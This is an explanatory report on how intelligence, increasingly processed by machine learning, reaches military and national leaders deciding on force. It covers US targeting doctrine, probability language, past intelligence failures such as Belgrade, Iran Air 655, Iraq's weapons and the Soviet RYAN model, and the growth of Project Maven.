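# Machine learning in the intelligence behind decisions to use force, from analysts to national leaders

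## How intelligence reaches those who decide on force

Military intelligence is information about an adversary that a state collects, checks and interprets so that its leaders and commanders can decide what to do. The people who decide whether to use force, or against what, have seldom seen the evidence themselves. A president reads a page or two or listens to a briefer, and a general looks at a ranked list. This material comes from analysts who work through satellite images, intercepted messages and agents' reports, increasingly with the help of machine learning, which is software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

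Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and offer a person information or recommendations but leave the decision to that person. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish these systems from automated self-defence, in which a machine would itself start the fighting. They also distinguish choosing targets in a war already under way from the resort to force, a state's decision whether to begin using armed force at all. Public discussion tends to conflate the two, and scholars have given the resort to force much less attention. Both decisions draw on many of the same agencies, so an error made in one office can appear in both.

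The United States has published an unusual amount about how intelligence reaches its own decision-makers on the use of force, mainly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the armed forces' shared doctrine for targeting. Doctrine describes how staffs should work, but it doesn't record what they did in a particular case, and commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

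### Three levels of decision

A head of government deciding whether to use force works from finished intelligence, meaning assessments that analysts have written and put through review, rather than raw reports. The US president regularly receives the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles from the agencies' work. For a large question, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, the National Intelligence Council drafts a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies argue over the wording, and the Director of National Intelligence issues it on behalf of them all. The analysts who wrote the first draft do not sign it. An estimate commonly takes weeks or months and a daily brief article perhaps a day, but news that an enemy is fuelling its missiles may leave the president a few hours or less to decide.

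In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) list the quantities that matter to a state that fears an attack: the damage it will suffer if it waits and the attack comes (A), the damage it will do if it strikes and no attack was coming (B), and the damage the enemy will inflict in reply to a first strike (C). If p is the probability of the attack, the expected harm is p × A from waiting and (1 − p) × B + C from striking first. Striking first does less harm only if p is greater than (B + C) / (A + B). With A at 100, B at 50 and C at 40, the threshold is 60 per cent. If the enemy's reply would do as much harm as the original attack, no probability is high enough. The calculation is crude and doesn't settle what the law permits, but it shows how much the decision can depend on p, which only the intelligence agencies can supply.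 Deeks and colleagues doubted that senior officials work through risks in such detail. They also thought, in 2018, that machine learning was probably several steps removed from national leaders, though it was already contributing to the analysis those leaders relied on.

A theatre commander running a campaign instead receives a single ranked list of targets, the joint integrated prioritized target list. The commanders of the air, land, sea and special operations forces nominate targets, and a staff merges their nominations into the list. A cut line on the draft marks how far down the list the available aircraft and weapons will probably reach. Intelligence and operations officers brief the plan together, and the commander approves, amends or rejects the list, or delegates approval to a subordinate. Air operations usually take about three days from guidance to take-off. At least five daily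 orders are in progress at any time. While crews fly today's, one staff assesses yesterday's and others prepare the next three.

An officer approving a single strike may have only minutes to decide. Such strikes fall under dynamic targeting, the doctrine's term for action against targets that were unexpected or were not scheduled in the current targeting cycle. The officer gets a location, a positive identification (confirmation, from observing and analyzing the target's characteristics, that it is what the staff believes it to be), an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby, and often a live picture. Intelligence staff vouch for the identification, and operations staff vouch that the target fits the rules. There may be no written assessment to sign. The public also knows least about this kind of decision, because the services' detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques,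 and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

Each of these levels delegates authority to the one below. The president and the Defense Secretary give strategic guidance, the commander turns it into objectives, priorities and criteria, and subordinates act within them. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend placing authority with whichever command post has the best information and direct contact with the crews. The exceptions are "sensitive" targets, whose likely civilian harm, political repercussions or environmental danger exceeds limits set in advance. These go back up to the Defense Secretary or the president for approval. A president may therefore decide both whether to go to war and whether to strike a single building in it, in each case using information that has already been summarized several times.

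### Likelihood and confidence

Summaries need words for uncertainty, but readers interpret ordinary words differently. "A serious possibility" can mean one chance in five to one reader and four in five to another. To address this, the United States has Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which ties seven pairs of expressions to ranges of probability. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, signed it in January 2015.

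| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

These expressions describe likelihood, which is how probable the analyst thinks an event is. Confidence is how good the analyst thinks the evidence for that judgement is, and analysts usually grade it as high, moderate or low. The directive bars them from stating both in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. An analyst might write that an attack within a month is likely, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement rests on a single source whose access to the information is unknown. Someone who hears only "likely"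 doesn't learn that next week's reporting could overturn the judgement.

The bands are also wide. In the calculation above, the threshold for striking first was 60 per cent, which falls inside the "likely" band. A president who reads only the word "likely" cannot tell whether the analysts' estimate is above or below that threshold.

In Britain, the last stage falls to the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the departments that will use the assessment, including the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A central staff drafts the assessment, specialists from across government review it, and the committee agrees one text for the prime minister and senior ministers. An American estimate, by contrast, stays with the intelligence agencies until the Director issues it, and an agency that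 disagrees can record its dissent in the text. The British system produces a common understanding sooner, but it also lets policy officials help decide the wording. British analysts have a probability scale too, with deliberate gaps between its bands, so that "likely" covers 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" covers 80 to 90.

### From collection to an approved target

Intelligence on targets, unlike national assessments, begins with the commander's objectives. Staff turn these into questions, and collection managers assign satellites, aircraft, listening posts and human sources to answer them. Demand for collection has generally exceeded supply, so someone has already judged a place worth watching before any analyst sees a picture of it.

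Analysts then combine the sources, starting with whole systems. They ask how an enemy's air defences or fuel supply works, which parts matter most, how quickly the enemy could repair or replace them, and how exposed they are. They turn to individual targets only after this. The doctrine defines a target as an entity that performs a function for the adversary. It may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation, or something virtual such as a website. A photograph can show a building's roof, but analysts have to infer the building's function, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that functional characteristics are often difficult to discern.

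Target development means identifying a possible target and documenting what it is, what it does and where it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) divide it into three stages. At the basic stage, a targeteer (a specialist in this work) establishes that the possible target is a distinct entity and opens an electronic folder on it. The intermediate stage adds enough information for other agencies to check the case and for staff to put the target on a list. The advanced stage adds the information a crew needs, including precise coordinates for each aimpoint.

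The finished folder describes the target, its function and its significance. It also lists the effect planners expect from hitting the target, its critical parts, nearby civilian objects, any intelligence that would be lost in a strike, and the sources, and it includes dated images and graphics. In deliberate planning, staff must recheck the graphics every five years, or sooner if another rule or operational need requires it. In a crisis, they must recheck the relevant ones as quickly as possible before operations begin. A graphic that passes gets a new "revalidated" date beside the old production date. A folder with four-year-old graphics can therefore meet the standard for peacetime planning, but its reliability in a sudden war depends on staff rechecking many targets at once, in a hurry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that careless work at this stage can lead to misidentified targets,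 wrong priorities, badly placed aimpoints, and in extreme cases strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

Two checks with similar names follow. In target vetting, intelligence staff check whether the information about a proposed target is accurate. Agencies outside the command review the case and return what the standards call votes, with comments. Target validation, usually done by a board of the commander's staff, checks whether striking the target serves the commander's aims and is allowed by law and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when forces may fire.

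A target can reach validation without having been vetted. Under the 2016 standards, the intermediate stage ends only when vetting is complete. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional, for targets that the commander thinks staff may have mischaracterised or that may have both civilian and military uses. Its reason is that checking every target would overload the agencies and leave too little attention for the doubtful ones. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the command can tell in advance which targets are doubtful, and nobody sends a target for checking when they are confident in a mistaken description of it. When a validation board considers an unvetted target, it judges the legality and purpose of striking it from a description that no outside agency has tested. Even when a target is vetted, an unfavourable vote does not stop a strike. Vetting is meant to clarify risk and uncertainty,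 and the commander keeps both the authority to attack and the responsibility for doing so.

Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on a type of munition. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. Planners match weapons to each target and estimate the civilian harm, and the results inform the ranked list that the commander approves. During this process, staff "condense" (the doctrine's word) each target's folder into a short brief.

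### Strike and damage assessment

On the day of a strike, crews and controllers work through six steps that the doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a planned target, these steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, but for an unexpected one, all of target development has to fit inside them, with less detail about the target. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through the first five steps by itself, with a much shorter round of approvals. Commanders must call off the attack at any point before the weapon lands if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. A later section covers the legal duties to verify targets.

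Battle damage assessment then proceeds in three phases. The first is a report on physical damage, due one to two hours after the information arrives. It often relies on one source, such as cockpit video. The second, due within four to six hours, draws on all sources to judge whether the target can still function and how long repairs would take. The third, issued daily, estimates the effect on the larger system, for example whether the enemy's air defences as a whole are weaker. The assessment also covers harm to civilians and civilian property.

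Two features of these reports affect their later use as evidence. First, analysts grade their confidence in physical damage as confirmed, probable or possible, so "probable" is a level of confidence here, whereas in a national assessment it means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent. Second, analysts judge lost function against what the folder recorded before the strike. If the folder wrongly listed a warehouse as a command post, a collapsed roof will look like a destroyed command post. The assessment can help analysts detect a bomb that missed, but it is much less useful for detecting one that accurately hit the wrong target.

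### What the machines do

Machine learning can be used at nearly every step described so far, and the US military combines much of it in one platform, the Maven Smart System.

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Developers show it many examples that people have already labelled, such as radio signals marked "air-defence radar" or "other", and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. It can then label new signals. It will make false positives, such as labelling an airport radar as military, and false negatives, such as missing a military one. Whoever sets the threshold for raising an alert trades one kind of error against the other, and that choice can be hard to see once the system is running.

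Computer vision applies the same idea to images. A vision model can draw a box around each vehicle in a satellite picture and label it as a truck or a launcher, covering more ground in an hour than a team could search in weeks. Because the model works from appearance, snow, camouflage, an odd camera angle or a type of building missing from the training examples can all raise its error rate. Even when it is right that a shed looks like known missile stores, the shed may hold grain. Human analysts have always had the same difficulty working out what a building is used for from how it looks.

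A language model, trained on an enormous quantity of writing, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Analysts can use one to translate, to search and summarise reports, or to draft an assessment. Erskine and Miller's claim that such models are not built to seek the truth and "always make things up", sometimes in agreement with reality, seems too strong. Developers also train the models to give correct answers, and a model has to learn a good deal about a subject to predict well about it. A narrower but serious worry is that a paragraph drafted by a model from one weak report can read as smoothly as one drafted from thirty good ones, and a busy reader takes smoothness as a sign of care.

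A model score is the number a model attaches to an output, such as 0.87 beside the label "missile store". It looks like a probability but often is not one. For scores to work as probabilities, developers must test the model and adjust it until, for example, about 87 per cent of the outputs scored around 0.87 are correct. Even then, the scores are reliable only for material similar to the test material. A score is also not a statement of confidence in Directive 203's sense, because it does not reflect any judgement about whether the image was recent or the source was honest.

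Scores are also misleading when analysts are looking for something rare. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 buildings in a province store missiles, and that a model detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other buildings. It will flag 45 buildings that hold missiles and 199 that do not, so fewer than one alert in five is right. The base rate, here 50 in 10,000, is how often something occurs before anyone considers a particular detection, and improving how alerts are displayed does not make up for ignoring it.

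In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already treat targeting software as decision support and encourage commanders to automate where they can, but they also warn against relying on automation for expertise. They give the example of weather data that passes directly between machines and reaches a planner who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it. The national target database they describe copies itself continuously among hundreds of sites, so mistakes spread as quickly as corrections.

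### One building, from image to president

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a long shed at the edge of a town. The image records the shed's dimensions, its shadows, tyre marks, three trucks and the date. A vision model labels the shed "missile store" with a score of 0.87. It also gives some weight to "farm building", but the screen shows only the top label, so the alternative is lost at this first step.

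An analyst finds two older images and an intercepted call about "deliveries" to the town. She writes that the shed likely stores missiles, but that her confidence is low because the caller never named the building. A targeteer opens a folder and puts her sentences in it with their sources. The entry for function needs a category, so the targeteer enters "missile storage", which can't show how likely that function is. Anyone who later searches the database by function will find the shed listed among the missile stores, without the word "likely".

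The command sends the case for vetting. One agency concurs but comments that the trucks resemble grain carriers. The comment stays in the folder, and the validation board's summary records only that the agencies concurred. The board correctly finds that missile stores are lawful targets and fit the commander's aims, and it puts the shed on the restricted list because of a clinic 150 metres away. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm from blast reaching the clinic. They leave out the chance that the shed is full of farm workers, because they assume it is a missile store.

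The shed is now line 14 on a ranked list, with a number, a name and a one-page brief. The clinic raises the estimate above the commander's limit, so the case goes up to the Defense Secretary and then to the president, in a package with five other sites. The president sees a slide headed "missile storage facilities", with a map, a phrase about civilian risk and a recommendation. He asks about the clinic because it is the reason the slide reached him, but he has no particular reason to ask about the trucks.

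He approves the list on condition that the strikes take place at night, and authority to carry them out passes back down the chain of command. The commander picks the date, and an operations centre assigns the aircraft. The last person who could notice a mistake is an officer with a live picture and a few minutes to check it. The officer's task is to confirm that the shed in the picture is the one in the folder, and it is the same shed.

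## What official inquiries found about earlier intelligence failures

Official inquiries have traced intelligence mistakes through real operations, all from before machine learning entered this work. Investigators can usually obtain the documents, put them in order and question the people who wrote them, sometimes under oath, so their reports give outsiders an unusually full account of how advice on using force took shape. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), on American intelligence about Iraq, drew on thousands of documents and interviews with hundreds of experts.

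Inquiries are best at establishing who knew something, when they knew it, and why it did not reach the person who needed it. They are a much poorer guide to how often the process works, because governments open them after disasters. If staff drop a caveat from nine summaries out of ten, a dropped caveat will be involved in most successes as well as most failures. Investigators also know what happened, which makes the vital clue easier to pick out than it was at the time. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of such work.

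### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, five American guided bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists (Intel Today, *On This Day*, 2022). The bombs struck the building they were aimed at. In July, CIA Director George Tenet told a House committee that the intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military and stood about 300 metres away (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

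CIA officers had a street address for the directorate, but an air strike needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997, but none of them showed the directorate. An officer then used intersection and resection, land-navigation techniques that locate a position by drawing lines from known points and finding where they cross, and identified the wrong building. These techniques give only approximate positions, and Tenet told the committee that they should not be used for aerial targeting.

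CIA staff reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody at any of them asked how the officer had found the location. Tenet said the error "took on the mantle of fact". The folder sent to the military carried no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

Those reviewers checked the coordinates only against what an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in the database for the same target. Tenet called this process circular. It might have caught a typing error, but not the choice of the wrong building. A search for protected sites nearby found nothing because every database still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases.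 Tenet pointed out that these databases exist to list targets, not places to avoid, and that agencies often cut database work first when resources are tight. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that he had already issued a secret paper in March 1999 that named the state of the databases among his main concerns.

One intelligence officer doubted the location. He had come across the proposal by chance and remembered seeing information that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found supporting evidence. Unaware that the building was on the target list, he left for a training course without passing the evidence on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was set for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and when he reached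 another, the aircraft was already on its way. People in Naples recalled him saying that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate, but he recalled trying to convey a more serious doubt. None of this reached a senior manager who could have stopped the attack.

Tenet was describing his own agency's failure in an open session, so he had reasons to leave things out. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing did not accept the American apology. Still, most of what Tenet disclosed was embarrassing to the CIA. He also asked the committee to remember that the allies had struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors. That is a fair point about the campaign, but it is less reassuring about the procedure that failed here, because the embassy was the only target the CIA had selected and assembled by itself.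 One failed attempt is not enough to establish that procedure's error rate, and the hundreds of successes came from other staffs using other methods. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section covers, again raises the question of whether anyone had updated a building's record.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf while the ship was fighting Iranian speedboats. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers and displays. The information in the system was mostly right, unlike in the Belgrade case.

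Recorded data showed that the crew's reports differed from what the system had registered. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the tapes show an aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code throughout. The crew of another American ship, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same flight and judged it not to be hostile. But the men in the *Vincennes* command centre reported a military code and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, concluded that a fast aircraft was descending towards them for a possible attack.

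The military code came from a different aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* explains how an operator attached that signal to the airliner. The officer in charge of air defence also saw the civilian code, but seeing it did not change his mind because he knew that Iranian military aircraft could transmit both. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The sailor found no scheduled flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

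Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings from the Navy's investigation blamed the operators. The design of the ship's Aegis system may also have contributed. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a weak source for such a detail, quotes an account in which Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet. Rogers asked about the old number and was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. If the account is right, the figures he heard were accurate, but the system's design made it easy to attach them to the wrong aircraft.

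Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a team of naval officers led the investigation, so they were judging their own service. But they had the tapes, which contradicted the crew on the airliner's altitude and speed. The team's explanation for the misreading is harder to verify. The investigators attributed the decision largely to the strain of the gun battle, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* noted that a year of training on Aegis had never exposed the crew to such pressure. The error was roughly the opposite of automation bias, discussed in a later section, in which people follow a machine's advice when their own check would have shown it to be wrong.

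### Iraq's weapons

The errors about Iraq built up over years, and there was plenty of time to check for them. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Council issued an estimate in which most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies also judged that Iraq had biological weapons, mobile plants to produce them, and probably chemical stocks of up to 500 tons. After the invasion of March 2003, searchers found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile plants and no substantial chemical stocks.

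The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, examined why US intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. It accepted that the analysts had started from a reasonable hypothesis, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and the agencies had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that they had underestimated its nuclear work. But the commission found that over time the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption".

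The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts found that the tubes could work in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They counted even evidence for rockets as evidence for centrifuges, so nothing could have changed their conclusion.

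Nearly everything the agencies had on the mobile plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. He reported through a foreign service, and according to the commission no American intelligence officer had met him. The estimate's readers could not tell how much of it depended on him. Serious doubts about him emerged inside the CIA before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about them, though he was trying to remove weak material from his speech. The speech also drew on a second source whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier. His reports stayed in circulation because the agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall reports from a known fabricator.

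The estimate's length probably made matters worse. It ran to 90 pages, almost twice the average, and the WMD Commission thought that its bulk suggested a wealth of evidence and encouraged people to rely on the Key Judgments at the front, which had fewer caveats. The agencies did include some warnings, including that they had only moderate confidence in their nuclear judgement and "low confidence" in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. The phrase "most agencies believe" was also a problem, because it could hide dissent from an agency that knew more about the subject than the majority did.

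The commissioners considered the President's Daily Brief even more misleading than the estimate. The WMD Commission's *Overview of the Report* describes the Brief and its companion for other senior officials as "more alarmist and less nuanced". The articles were too short to convey much doubt, and the headlines were too short to convey any. Some articles attributed a claim to several sources when it rested very heavily on one. A series of articles from the same source could also seem like mounting evidence. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if the weapons exist as if they do not. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds that the weapons exist by about a thousand, but ten retellings of one report should only double them.

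Readers contributed to the repetition. When an official asked a briefer a follow-up question, the answer usually came back as another article, which other officials also received. One person's question could therefore make it seem to the others that the body of intelligence was growing. The commission suspected that people who had read these articles for months read more confidence into the estimate than its authors intended, though it had seen only a limited selection of the articles. Robb also said, as UPI (2005) reported, that senior officials read the Brief mainly to find out what would drive the president's schedule that day. If so, the Brief may have influenced those officials less than its wording suggests, but the same can't be assumed of the president.

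Long after the estimate's conclusions had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the commission that he would still give it an "A". The commissioners took him to mean that it had met the agencies' own standards, and they thought the problem was that an estimate with such flawed conclusions could meet them.

Analysts told the commission that political pressure had never changed their judgements. The commissioners accepted this, but noted that the atmosphere did not encourage scepticism. They had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so their report is weak evidence on whether leaders ignored warnings they received, though it is strong evidence on what the agencies failed to tell them.

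When the British government turned secret assessments into a public dossier in September 2002, it also left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence. Lord Butler's review concluded that the dossier's language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, RFE/RL (2004) reported. The review also found that the Secret Intelligence Service had not examined its human sources closely enough, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004).

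The Iraq Inquiry (2016), under Sir John Chilcot, could also examine what ministers did. In his foreword to the dossier, Tony Blair called Iraq a current and serious threat to Britain. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, Chilcot found that this was Blair's belief and not the view of the committee, which thought Iraq's ambitions were limited to its own region and its internal problems. Chilcot also criticised the committee for not making clear to Blair that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Irish Times' *Chilcot report* notes that the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, was still advising three days before the invasion that Iraq possessed them. Neither the committee nor policy officials had examined the possibility that Iraq had none.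 The British practice of agreeing on one text did not protect against an assumption that intelligence and policy officials shared.

After Butler's report, the committee began to put a box on the front page of each assessment stating the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it. The inquiry's chapter *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* quotes Scarlett's evidence about this change. The box is a sensible remedy for this particular failure, since a minister who reads only the front page will at least see the weaknesses.

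### The Soviet model of the nuclear balance

The closest historical precedent for algorithmic advice on whether to use force is a Soviet computer model of the early 1980s. The fullest official account in English is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified part of the review in 2015.

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the 1970s to measure what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, the overall balance of military, economic and political power. Its name, RYAN or VRYAN, abbreviates the Russian for a nuclear missile attack, and the V stands for "surprise". The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. State planners supplied figures on the budget,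 labour, natural resources and currency reserves, and about 200 KGB employees entered new data. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received monthly reports based on the model.

The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
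| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score had fallen below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and could not tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo's thinking.

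The score measured relative strength. It served as a warning of attack only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to strike once it was far enough ahead. A larger database could make the measurement more precise without testing that assumption. No one could calibrate the thresholds either, because no nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear first strike on another. A score of 45 therefore did not correspond to any probability of war, although it looked exact. The board suspected that this apparent precision appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

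The KGB also sent its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Yuri Andropov, then its head, told a KGB conference in May 1981 that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Officers received long lists of things to watch, including NATO's war plans and the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Some thought the instructions were poorly conceived because of tight deadlines.

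From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. This is good practice in principle, because otherwise headquarters hears only from people with alarming news. But none of the political officers working on the programme in London believed that an attack was close, and the station sent alarmist reports anyway to satisfy Moscow. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) cites a former KGB officer who said that information from the programme went into daily briefing books for the Politburo. Soviet leaders were therefore treating reports that their own fears had prompted as evidence of danger. The review does not establish how much of this reporting entered the computer model, so the evidence of distortion is clearer for the briefings than for the model's score.

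In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The following year, American agencies wrote in two estimates that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board concluded that the fear had been real and that the president had received assessments that understated the risk. Fischer also thought the fear was real, but he doubted that the superpowers had been in a crisis likely to end in nuclear war.

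The board conceded that some of its confidence came from information that analysts did not have in 1984. It objected mainly that they had chosen one explanation and explained away the facts that did not fit. It wanted them to set out each major explanation with a rough probability and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 propaganda might reasonably have looked like the likeliest explanation for the Soviet statements, but dismissing a real fear of attack would have been more dangerous than mistaking propaganda for fear. In the calculation that Deeks and colleagues describe, an unlikely event can likewise determine the decision if it would do enough harm.

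The officers running Able Archer had no such analysis. When they saw evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, they did not respond. The board judged that they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

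## Machine learning in target analysis and command

The Soviet model needed about 200 people to supply its data, whereas American target analysts had more data than they could review. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded so much video that some of it was never watched. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven to use machine-learning models for the first review of such video. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it until late 2021.

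News reports use "Maven" for both this programme, which develops image-recognition models among other things, and the Maven Smart System, the platform where staff see those models' output alongside much other intelligence. A figure for Maven's accuracy may describe a single model, so readers need to check which is meant.

### From drone video to a shared platform

The fullest account of the project's early years is Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, wonders whether people on the project sometimes gave Manson a curated view. Even so, they told her about many failures. By the end of 2017 the team had models running on drone footage over Somalia, but the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped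 them get some value from it, and during one live raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

The troops had some reason to tolerate that error rate, because during a raid a screener can dismiss a false alarm with a glance, while a missed gunman can kill someone. The same rate would be much harder to defend in software whose detections are added to a target list.

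The early models also made only coarse distinctions. Manson told Democracy Now!, in *The AI War on Iran* (2026), that Microsoft found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. Maven's backers had hoped for software that could tell men, women and children apart. An object might occupy as few as three pixels. Experienced screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The label "person" alone doesn't help anyone decide whether someone is a lawful target.

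Google, an early partner in Maven, chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-integration company, meanwhile built a platform to display Maven's detections. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing the platform for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a term meant to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting. According to Kraus, the corps passed on 70 of these on some days and 267 on the busiest. Manson describes a case in which the Ukrainians hit a missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it.

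The platform then spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as space. NATO bought its own version in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number of users at more than 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Manson had reported more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March, below Mazol's January figure, so the counts probably measure different things. The Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

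A March 2026 memo also made Maven a program of record. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) explains that this was a way to give it stable funding. The same memo moved oversight to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that outside experts have since urged the renamed office to publish as much as its predecessor did.

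### From a data feed to an approved strike

The most detailed public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. Most of the evidence therefore came from Palantir and its customer, the Pentagon, and a demonstration shows only how software performs when everything works.

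The process begins with data feeds. In 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected its version to 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The platform can take in drone video, radar images from satellites, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many sensors use their own formats, and before Maven analysts sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Cukor recalled that they spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are a founder's rough impression, but it is plausible that Maven reduced the time spent gathering data.

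These feeds may not be independent. If several of them take a building's function from the same entry in a target database, their agreement is no better evidence for that function than the database check was for the Belgrade coordinates.

In the second step, computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that resembles what their developers trained them to find. Some such filter is hard to avoid because there is so much imagery. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book.

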